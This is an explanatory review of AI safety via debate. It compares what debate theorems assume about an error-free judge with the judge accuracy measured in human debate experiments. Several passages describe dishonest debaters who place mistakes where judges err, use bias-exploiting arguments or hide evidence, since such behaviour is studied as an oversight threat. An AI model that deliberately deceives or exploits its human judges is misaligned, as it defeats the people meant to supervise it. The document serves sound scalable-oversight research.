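# Human judge accuracy in AI debate experiments and the error limits of debate theorems

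## What debate experiments measure and what debate theorems prove

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer, or even check, without help. Two AI systems argue for their answers to the same question, and a human judge decides which of them wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Experimenters have since measured how often people judging debates choose the right answer, which is about 70 to 90 percent of the time on reading-comprehension questions. Theorists have proved that debates with certain rules lead to the truth, and their proofs either treat the judge's answers as correct by definition or allow only small errors.

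The judgement scored in a debate experiment answers a different question from the judgement required by the theorems, so a score of, say, 88 percent does not by itself show that people are good enough judges for the theorems to apply. The difference is easiest to see by following a debate from its opening claim to its end.

### The debate game

Developers train language models partly on human ratings. A person compares answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones the person preferred. This can reward wrong answers when the person cannot tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct. Researchers usually call this problem scalable oversight, and debate is one of the methods for addressing it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes these methods as ways of reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably.

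In a debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge names the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one debater's win is the other's loss), and training rewards each debater for winning. The two can be copies of one model, so that neither is more capable than the other. After training, users can skip the debate and ask for the answer.

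Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, being right is the best way to win, and a judge who knows far less than the debaters can still reward honesty. They write that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. The first debater, customarily called Alice, recommends Alaska, and the second, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of objections to a factual claim that the judge can assess, rather than listing the merits of both places.

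### From ten steps to one

An arithmetic example shows the narrowing more exactly. Suppose the question is what number you get by starting at 40 and carrying out ten operations in order, and the judge has time to check only one operation. The right answer is 76. Alice says 71 because she got a step wrong.

| Step | Operation | Correct result | Alice's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add 25 | 65 | 65 |
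| 2 | subtract 23 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | multiply by 2 | 84 | 84 |
| 4 | subtract 27 | 57 | 57 |
| 5 | add 66 | 123 | 123 |
| 6 | subtract 48 | 75 | 75 |
| 7 | multiply by 3 | 225 | 215 |
| 8 | subtract 90 | 135 | 125 |
| 9 | add 17 | 152 | 142 |
| 10 | divide by 2 | 76 | 71 |

The judge never sees this table, only Alice's 71 and Bob's 76. The rules require Alice to state her result after step 5, which is 123. Bob accepts it, so the mistake must be in steps 6 to 10. Alice then has to give a result from the middle of those steps, and she says 125 after step 8. Bob disputes it, which leaves steps 6 to 8. He accepts her result of 75 after step 6 but disputes her 215 after step 7. The disagreement is now about step 7 alone, where Alice claims that 75 times 3 is 215. This is the disputed step, the one step of a long argument that the debaters disagree about and the judge has to check. The judge multiplies,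 gets 225, and Bob wins.

Alice could have lied earlier, for instance about the result after step 5, but it would not have helped her. Every disputed stretch starts with a right number and ends with a wrong one. Whatever result she gives for the middle, one of the two halves also starts right and ends wrong, and Bob picks that half. If she had answered 76 and given only correct results, every step Bob could have challenged would have been correct.

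The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of steps. Ten steps took four intermediate results, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to counting the prime numbers below a large limit. Alice states how many primes are in the whole range and how many are in its lower half, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they repeat this with that half until one number is left. For a limit of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, this takes 100 halvings, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality.

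Their theorem generalizes this. A judge who can only do quick computations can settle only quickly solvable problems alone. If an adviser can supply a solution for checking, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, the class that computer scientists call NP. Each further exchange adds a layer to the question, which becomes whether Alice can make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on, after which the judge says yes. When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question, these layers cover all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomially growing amount of memory, however long it runs. The proof takes two lines because a textbook result already puts every PSPACE problem into this alternating form.

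The theorem has two conditions. Both debaters must play optimally, which generally requires unlimited computing power, and the judge must answer the last small question correctly. Irving and colleagues state the second condition openly, modelling judges as "limited but free of error". Later work has considerably changed the requirements on the debaters and further reduced the judge's workload. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which Alice writes out the entire computation at once and Bob points to one place in it. For a circuit of a million logic gates, the checker then needs to read only about 23 bits, so each answer matters more.

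### The judge in the theorems

Theorists model the judge as a human oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theory of debate models human judgement this way, and they do the same. Their oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and its answer to a smallest question is true by definition.

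In the ten-step example, this means that a judge's arithmetic mistake can count as the right answer. Suppose the judge forgets to carry when multiplying. To work out 75 times 3, this judge writes down the 5 of 15, then puts 21 in front of it, and gets 215 instead of 225. If this judge is the one in the box, 215 becomes the right result of step 7, and 71 becomes the right answer to the whole question. The debate delivers 71, and the theorem remains true because it is about what follows from the judge's own answers.

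Defining truth this way is more reasonable than it looks, because many of the questions debate is meant for have no independent answer to check against. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an informal account of this kind of theory, gives the example of reviewing studies on caffeine and learning. One step is to decide whether a particular study has clear methodological flaws, and there may be no standard for that beyond what a competent person would conclude.

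The oracle can also be random. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* gives each question a probability distribution over answers, because people do not always answer the same question in the same way. Given some independent standard of truth, it then makes sense to speak of a per-step error, written ε: the probability that a judge wrongly answers one small question to which the debaters have narrowed the dispute. (The same post uses ε for the share of questions that people get wrong. The two agree when the small question is a random draw from those questions.)

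A judge's errors can be random or systematic, and the difference matters more than the size of ε may suggest. A judge who knows how to carry but slips one time in ten makes random errors, which average out over repetitions, so a majority of five independent attempts would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. The judge who never carries makes a systematic error, one that the same judge, or most judges, will repeat on the same question, and would answer 215 on all five attempts. Alice can also partly choose where to put her mistake, and training rewards her for putting it where judges fail, which for this judge is step 7. UK AISI warns that the questions on which trained debaters end up may be very unlike those people normally answer, so a low error rate on ordinary questions does not guarantee a low error rate in those debates.

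Theorists state their results as two guarantees that hold whatever the opponent does. Completeness means that a true claim wins with at least a stated probability, and soundness means that a false claim loses with at least a stated probability. In the ten-step game with an error-free judge, both probabilities are 100 percent. If the judge errs one time in ten on any single step, both fall to 90 percent, because the judge sometimes rejects a correct step from an honest Alice and sometimes accepts a false step from a dishonest one.

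### The judge in the experiments

Experimenters measure judge accuracy, the share of debates after which the judge picks the answer that the experimenters have marked correct. Unlike per-step error, it applies to the debate as a whole. In the ten-step example, an experimenter would show the judge the exchange, ask "76 or 71?", and record whether the judge answered 76.

A judge might reply correctly after multiplying 75 by 3, because they liked Bob's manner, or by guessing, since a guess between two answers is right half the time. A judge can also get the whole question wrong without making any per-step error. Suppose Bob carelessly sends the judge to step 4. The judge subtracts 27 from 84, correctly finds 57, and Alice wins with a false answer.

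The 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues contains both the PSPACE theorem and an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge in the experiment was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 percent of the images. That figure measures the whole game, because the classifier weighs the six pixels together and the debate does not end in a small question with its own right answer. It also depends on the rules. With the same judge, it fell to 74.4 percent when the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance.

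Experiments with human judges have the same form. In the newest, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants read a debate between two copies of a language model and then chose one of two statements. The debaters in such a set-up don't have to narrow the argument to a single step. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe problems with the free-form debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in 2019. The dishonest debater ignored requests to focus on one part of the argument, or pretended not to understand the question, and the two sides often ended up repeating their most persuasive points. The team then wrote rules that made the debaters pursue one claim at a time, but its target was still for judges to identify the correct answer to the whole question more than 90 percent of the time.

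*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) presents its experiments as a test of a "narrower prerequisite", whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal than other arrangements do, and leaves the full safety argument untested. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives a draft of that argument, setting out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. One of its key assumptions is that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that people would actually be judging.

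Irving and colleagues inferred from the PSPACE argument that there is "some threshold of judge performance" above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. They asked whether humans are above it, and how reliable a judge must be is still an open question. Accuracies of 70 to 90 percent in debate experiments don't by themselves show how often the judge is right at the disputed step. An accuracy of 88 percent puts humans above the threshold only if we assume that the judge errs on at most 12 percent of small questions and that this error rate is low enough. Concluding that humans are below the threshold also requires an assumption, that the judge's mistakes in the other 12 percent of debates happened at a disputed step, when those debates may never have reached one.

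## Reading the accuracy figures from reading-comprehension debates

The accuracies of 70 to 90 percent come mostly from one kind of experiment, in which people judge a debate about a short story they haven't read. Four studies with human judges took their questions from the same dataset. The two later studies, which hid the story from the judge, found that debate helped, but the two earlier ones, which let the judge look at it, did not.

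### A story that only the debaters can read

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of the texts are science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. Writers read a whole text, then wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers.

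Two groups of people then tried the questions. One group had the text for 40 seconds and five more seconds to answer, enough to skim or search for a word. The other group could read for as long as they liked, and the answer most of them chose was marked correct. Questions that most of the hurried group got wrong went into a subset called HARD, which has 3,360 questions. Debate experimenters prefer this subset because debaters have little to add to a question that a quick search can settle.

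Even people who have read the text don't always agree with the answer key. Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each question in a sample, and the majority chose the marked answer 93.5 percent of the time, or 89.1 percent on HARD questions. The later debate studies kept only questions on which all the readers with no time limit had chosen the marked answer, so their best achievable score is probably somewhat higher than 89 percent.

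For a debate, the experimenters keep two of the four answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. In the later studies the debaters have the whole story, while the judge has only the question, the two answers, and whatever the debaters write and quote. This information asymmetry stands in for a future in which AI systems know things their supervisors don't, but not for a difference in reasoning ability, since the judge may reason as well as the debaters or better.

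Fiction suits this purpose because general knowledge is little help to judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 91 percent of the probabilities that judges gave before the debate started were between 45 and 55 percent.

### Judges who could look at the story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for either the right or the wrong answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. The opposing arguments were independent, so neither replied to the other. The researchers recruited 194 online workers as judges, three for each question, and gave them 90 seconds with the full story. The judges saw only the story in one condition, the story and the quotations in another, and the story, the quotations and the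 arguments in the last.

Quotations improved the workers' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. Accuracy was between 63 and 70 percent with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. It rose to between 72 and 74 percent with quotations, and was between 68 and 72 percent with both quotations and arguments. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

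One possible reason was that the debaters had not rebutted each other's arguments. The same group tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) by adding a round of counter-arguments. They also gave judges up to five minutes per judgement and used only the better-performing half of the 32 judges from a pilot. Judges could abstain if unsure.

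After reading the arguments and counter-arguments, these judges answered 72.2 percent of questions correctly and 20.7 percent incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. With only the story and quotations, they answered 74.8 percent correctly and 17.5 percent incorrectly. The arguments had no statistically significant effect. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, since members of the research team rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

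The study also gives a reason to be careful with any single accuracy figure. Judges who read arguments were right in 78 percent of the answers they gave, excluding abstentions. This figure rose to 83 percent after the researchers changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better for anyone less than 75 percent sure. The judges' added practice by then may account for some of the rise, but they also abstained about three times as often.

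One question in the two-turn study shows how access to the story changes the judge's task. It asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped a group of people. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that masters who want their captives undamaged are probably bounty hunters. The other side replied that the story never mentions any. A judge with the story can search for the term and stop reading the debate, but a judge without it has to notice whether the writer defending the wrong answer ever quotes a passage that mentions bounty hunters. The later studies required this kind of judgement.

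### Two debaters against one consultant

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and removed the fixed limit on rounds. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave an updated probability after each round, and decided when to stop. The average debate took 2.7 rounds and revealed only 3.5 percent of the story.

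The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues to the judge alone. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time and had twice as much space per round as a debater. Consultancy is a better baseline for testing debate than no help, because a consultant also supplies quotations, which had already helped in the single-turn study.

Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 human debates and 74 percent of 96 human consultancies. The p-value is 0.04, so if the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 4 percent of the time. The size of the benefit is much less certain, since a 95 percent interval for the difference, calculated from those numbers, runs from about zero to 21 percentage points.

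The timing of the experiment may have favoured debate. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, and they write that participants were by then experienced with debates but still gaining experience with consultancies. The difference remained just significant (p = 0.0487) when they adjusted for which people had judged in each condition, but that adjustment can't remove the effect of a person having practised one task more than the other.

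When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 percent of 87 debates and 80 percent of 76 consultancies. This seems to be because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it argued alone for the wrong answer, judges were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60 percent of the time. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. In debates, 35 percent of the text it quoted repeated its earlier quotes, compared with 3 percent for the human debaters.

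Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find an advantage for debate with AI debaters. They used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and made it more persuasive by having it write 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of the model, which like the judge couldn't see the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round a debater could write up to 150 words and a consultant up to 300. Software checked every quotation against the story and showed the judge whether it matched word for word.

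The researchers hired 30 people and kept 21 as judges, chosen for the quality of their explanations and for how often they agreed with the others. These judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions, without being told whether they were right. They chose the marked answer in 88 percent of debates and 78 percent of consultancies. In half of the conditions, the judge could question the debaters or the consultant during the exchange, and in the other half the judge read a finished transcript. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both cases (p = 0.048 with questions and p = 0.001 without). Asking questions made no difference to accuracy in debates.

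The paper's abstract compares the 88 percent with a naive baseline of 60 percent, which is the accuracy of people who saw the question and the two answers but no transcript. That baseline comes from a separate run of 480 judgements on 24 other questions. The 28-point difference includes the effect of everything in a transcript, including the quotations, as well as the effect of having an opponent. The 10-point difference between debate and consultancy is a better estimate of what an opponent adds, because transcripts in both conditions had the same word limit.

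The 88 percent accuracy is probably not a lucky result from one batch of questions, because accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86 and 92 percent across all the experiments Khan and colleagues ran with GPT-4 models, each on different questions. But it depends on the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues point out that without one, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not find out. In a survey halfway through the project, 81 percent of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

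### How sure the judges were

Both of the later studies asked judges for probabilities as well as answers. Michael and colleagues scored their judges with a formula that rewards honest probabilities:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who says 50 percent immediately scores −1. Ignoring the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is 95 percent sure of the right answer scores −0.07, which is 0.93 better than saying 50 percent, and one who is 95 percent sure of the wrong answer scores −4.32, which is 3.32 worse.

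The average score was −0.89 in human debates, −1.24 in human consultancies, −1.20 in GPT-4 debates and −1.16 in GPT-4 consultancies. Judges of GPT-4 consultancies were right 80 percent of the time, but their average score was worse than if they had read nothing and answered 50 percent. Part of the shortfall comes from the penalty for extra rounds, and the rest comes from overconfident mistakes. Judges of human debates scored better, but they were still overconfident when they were at least 95 percent sure, because they were right 88 percent of the time in those cases.

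Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges were right more often in debates than their stated confidence implied. These judges had spent an hour or two on a calibration exercise, which teaches people to match their confidence to how often they are right, and the interface didn't accept probabilities above 95 percent. Either could explain the difference from the earlier study, though neither paper tests this.

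Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. In debates where the judge only read a transcript, 65 percent of judgements were made with at least 75 percent confidence, and 94 percent of those were right. By subtraction, about 77 percent of the rest were right. A supervisor who can leave some questions undecided would thus get a considerably lower error rate than the headline figure, though it would still be 6 percent.

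### Where the wrong answers came from

Both teams read every wrongly judged debate and recorded the causes of the error, often several for one debate. The most common cause was a mistake by the debater arguing for the right answer. Michael and colleagues found that this debater had failed to present important evidence in 46 percent of the wrongly judged human debates. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the debater had chosen poor quotations in 67 percent of those debates. Often the debater never quoted a passage from the story that clearly proved the right answer or disproved a claim by the opponent.

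Judges also made mistakes. Michael and colleagues found that the judge overlooked a clear argument in 38 percent of the wrongly judged debates and was misled by a false intuition in 29 percent. In 33 percent, the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer, which left the debaters no chance to respond. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in such cases but did not test whether it helps. In Khan and colleagues' debates, which had a fixed length, the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25 percent of the wrongly judged debates and made an invalid logical leap in only 2 percent.

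In consultancies, by contrast, judges went wrong mainly because they couldn't get the decisive evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it. This happened in 52 percent of the wrongly judged human consultancies in the earlier study and 74 percent of the wrongly judged AI consultancies in the later one. In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage. These figures are the most direct evidence in either study for how debate helps.

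The percentages for debaters' mistakes may be somewhat too high, because the researchers knew the right answer and had the story in front of them, and a missed quotation looks more obvious in hindsight. But the general finding is plausible, and it means some wrong judgements were reasonable conclusions from what the judge saw.

### Stronger debaters

If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, as Irving and colleagues proposed, accuracy should rise as both debaters improve. The evidence from human judges supports this, but it is limited. Michael and colleagues found accuracy of 84 percent with human debaters and 78 percent with GPT-4, a weaker debater, but the difference was not statistically significant. Khan and colleagues also tested two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, in an experiment with 519 judgements on 32 new questions. People judged those debates less accurately than the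 ones in any of the GPT-4 experiments.

Most of the evidence for a steady rise comes from language models acting as judges. Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 versions of AI debaters and gave each an Elo rating, as used in chess, based on how often it convinced a model judge. The judge chose the right answer more often when copies of a higher-rated debater debated each other. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

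Those ratings didn't match the results from human judges well. GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141, Claude 2.1 had 79 and GPT-3.5 had −60. Human judges gave very similar results for Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, even though their ratings are 139 points apart, compared with 62 for Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models differ in what persuades them, so the rise measured with model judges can't be assumed to hold for human judges.

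Stronger liars could also do better than those in the experiments. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the dishonest side may have a winning strategy that their debaters didn't discover. Khan and colleagues report that their models, whose training encourages honesty, tended to concede when assigned the wrong answer. They adjusted the instructions to reduce this, since a debater who concedes makes the judge look more accurate. The AI debaters in both studies date from 2023, so neither study shows how people would judge debates between the much more capable models of 2026.

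### The accuracies and their margins

Several well-known results don't belong in a comparison of human judges because their judges were language models. These include the results in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024), and the 76 percent for debate in the abstract of Khan and colleagues' paper.

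The table gives the human results. The last column shows Wilson intervals, a standard measure of how far a percentage could be off by chance, calculated here from the accuracies and the numbers of judgements. Khan and colleagues don't state how many of their 953 judgements were debates, but they write that each judge did about the same number in every condition, so half are assumed to be debates here. The two 2022 studies don't state the number of judgements, so intervals can't be calculated for them. Their accuracies also aren't comparable with the later ones, because their judges could see the story.

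| Study | Condition | Judgements | Accuracy | Error rate | 95% interval for accuracy (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Story and quotations | Not stated | 72–74% | 26–28% | None |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Story, quotations and arguments | Not stated | 68–72% | 28–32% | None |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Story and quotations | Not stated | 74.8% | 17.5% (7.7% abstained) | None |
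| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Story, quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | Not stated | 72.2% | 20.7% (7.1% abstained) | None |
| Michael and colleagues | Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 26% | 64–82% |
| Michael and colleagues | Human debate | 154 | 84% | 16% | 78–89% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 20% | 70–88% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 22% | 68–86% |
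| Khan and colleagues | No transcript | 480 | 60% | 40% | 56–64% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo consultancy | About 476 | 78% | 22% | 74–81% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo debate | About 476 | 88% | 12% | 85–91% |

The true intervals are wider than these because the formula treats every judgement as independent. In both later studies, the same people judged many debates, and several debates could be about the same question, so one careless judge or awkward question can produce several mistakes. Accuracy also varied a good deal between judges. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged.

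If all the judges always gave the same answer to the same question, the 47 questions would provide only as much information as 47 judgements, and the interval around the 88 percent would be roughly 76 to 95 percent instead of 85 to 91. The real uncertainty is somewhere in between, because the judges sometimes disagreed. When Khan and colleagues combined several people's judgements of the same question, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose to between 95 and 98 percent, which could not have happened if the judges had always agreed. Even the wider interval is well above the 60 percent accuracy of people without a transcript, but it allows for an error rate anywhere from 5 to 24 percent.

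## Comparing human judges on questions outside reading comprehension

People judging debates about unfamiliar short stories start with almost no opinion, but supervisors of AI systems will often have opinions, and some of those will be wrong. In two experiments where judges already had beliefs about the question, they chose the right answer after 58 percent of debates in one and 70 percent in the other. The 70 to 90 percent range therefore doesn't hold for human judges in general.

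### Debates about science and technology

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, with ten pairs for each of ten topics that few people know well, such as quantum computers, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. They also wrote a more general pair for each topic. For supersonic aircraft, the general pair was about whether people have ever built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. In one of the specific pairs, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and later decided that such flights weren't viable.

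Participants chose a general statement, then a specific one, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each participant then read a single three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose between the specific statements again. About half started from the false general belief. The researchers ran five experiments and report 507 judgements, although the groups in their results add up to 493.

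The debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see, so judges had no verified quotations to rely on. The debaters' only advantage was that the model knew more about these topics than most people do. In the debate about American policy, the debater defending the true statement mentioned that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The opponent replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't really exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on.

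Of the 92 judges who read a debate and answered alone, 41.3 percent were right before reading it and 57.6 percent were right afterwards (p = 0.028, adjusted for the number of tests). Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent among judges with the false general belief and from 61.7 to 70.2 percent among those with the true belief. Neither change was significant on its own, because each group had fewer than 50 people.

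An accuracy of 57.6 percent from 92 people isn't clearly better than guessing, since its 95 percent interval runs from 47 to 67 percent. In two of the other experiments, participants also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent among 127 people in one, and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent among 105 people in the other. Across all 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent, with an interval of 53 to 64 percent for the final accuracy. So people probably do better than chance after these debates, but the average gain is nearer to 10 percentage points than to the 16 found among the 92 people.

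Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among its 80 judges, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The debate judges happened to start 10 points lower than the consultancy judges and so had more room to improve, which makes the two methods harder to compare. The debate judges' final accuracy was 9 points higher, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference of that size about a quarter of the time.

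In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different one on the same topic. For example, after the debate about American policy, they could be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent on the original statement before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that judges learned something about the topic, rather than just which debater to believe. The evidence is weak because 58.4 percent was not significantly above chance.

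Some of the judges' errors may reflect flaws in the answer key. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check them. The supposedly false statement about American policy is partly right, because the government paid to develop a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971. A well-informed judge could reasonably choose it.

### Voting and discussion

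Group votes produced the most accurate answers in these experiments. After collecting their data, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had separately read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority answer was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. When they weighted votes by confidence, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 percent. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028), but after the debate the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority.

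With weighted voting, groups were right 86 percent of the time after the debate when most members held the true general belief, and 44 percent of the time when most held the false one. Individual judges with the false belief were also right 44 percent of the time. How much a panel can reduce error therefore depends on whether its members tend to make the same mistakes.

Discussing a debate made judges more confident without clearly improving their accuracy. In one experiment, small groups read a debate and then talked in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In a separate experiment, each person discussed the debate with two language models that defended opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could easily be due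 to chance, and confidence again rose by 5 points.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 121 claims about COVID-19, including topics many people have strong feelings about, such as masks and vaccines. Experts had labelled each claim true or false by checking it against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

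The researchers surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines don't work. The debaters and the consultant were GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and they could cite web pages that the judge couldn't open. For the false side, the researchers deliberately supplied pages containing misinformation. A debate had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions in each.

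Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over another 448 sessions with a consultant. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy lowered it from 63.4 to 56.0 percent among mainstream judges but raised it from 59.3 to 64.3 percent among sceptics. Debate therefore had a large advantage over consultancy for mainstream judges, but for sceptics the advantage was under 5 points and not statistically significant.

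In consultancy, a single adviser often changed judges' minds. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the right one. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49 percent of the time when the consultant argued against it. Among mainstream judges, the figure was 40 percent, which accounts for most of their loss in accuracy.

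The comparison probably favours debate because Rahman and colleagues selected the debate judges after the consultancy sessions. They chose 51 of the 68 judges, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had also practised on a similar task. Before hearing any arguments, they were only slightly more accurate than the consultancy judges, but starting accuracy doesn't measure how well judges handle arguments, which was the basis for selecting them.

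### Trust in the AI and biased arguments

Judges can also have beliefs about the AI system itself. In the experiments above, the judge didn't know which answer the model would have given if asked directly, but a real supervisor often will. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it, and the other half only chatted. The arguments made no difference to accuracy overall, though they helped on questions that the model had got wrong. The model was right on 75 percent of the questions, so participants could have reached that accuracy by always agreeing with it.

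In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. Arguments designed to exploit a cognitive bias shifted judgements towards the debater using them by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). Among the judges who saw such arguments and explained their choice, 62 percent sided with the debater using them.

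### Why the accuracies differ

The table gives accuracy before and after each procedure, with the number of judgements in brackets.

| Study | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | All | 41.3% → 57.6% (92) | 51.3% → 48.8% (80) |
| Carro and colleagues | True general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% (47) | 60.4% → 58.3% (48) |
| Carro and colleagues | False general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% (45) | 37.5% → 34.4% (32) |
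| Rahman and colleagues | All | 63.2% → 70.1% (448) | 61.4% → 60.0% (448) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% (232) | 63.4% → 56.0% (227) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% (216) | 59.3% → 64.3% (221) |

The COVID-19 judges started 22 points higher than the technology judges and gained less than half as much, so their higher final accuracy isn't evidence that debate works better for COVID-19. Gains aren't a fair measure either, because people who start out mostly wrong have more room to improve. Of the groups in the table that read debates, judges with a false belief about technology gained the most, but they were also the only group still wrong more often than right.

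Overall accuracy also depends on the proportion of judges who held the false belief. Carro and colleagues aimed for an even split between true and false beliefs, which helps show whether debate changes minds in both directions. If only 10 percent of the judges had held the false belief, and each group had performed as it did in the experiment, overall accuracy after debate would have been about 68 percent. With 90 percent holding the false belief, it would have been 47 percent.

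How much judges' beliefs matter depends on the questions. The technology statements were written so that someone with the false general belief would tend to choose the false specific statement, and the two groups of debate judges started 42 points apart. The COVID-19 claims had no such link to the judges' views, and mainstream and sceptical judges started only 2 points apart. The COVID-19 study shows that debate can help people with very different views, but it is weaker evidence on whether debate can overcome a false belief that leads directly to the wrong answer.

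Even similar questions can differ greatly in difficulty. Among people who explained their choice in the detective-story study by Liu and colleagues, 72 percent were right about one story and 29 percent about another. Judges were also right more often when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first (63 percent versus 41 percent). But there were only four stories, and every debate about a given story used the same speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some or all of this gap.

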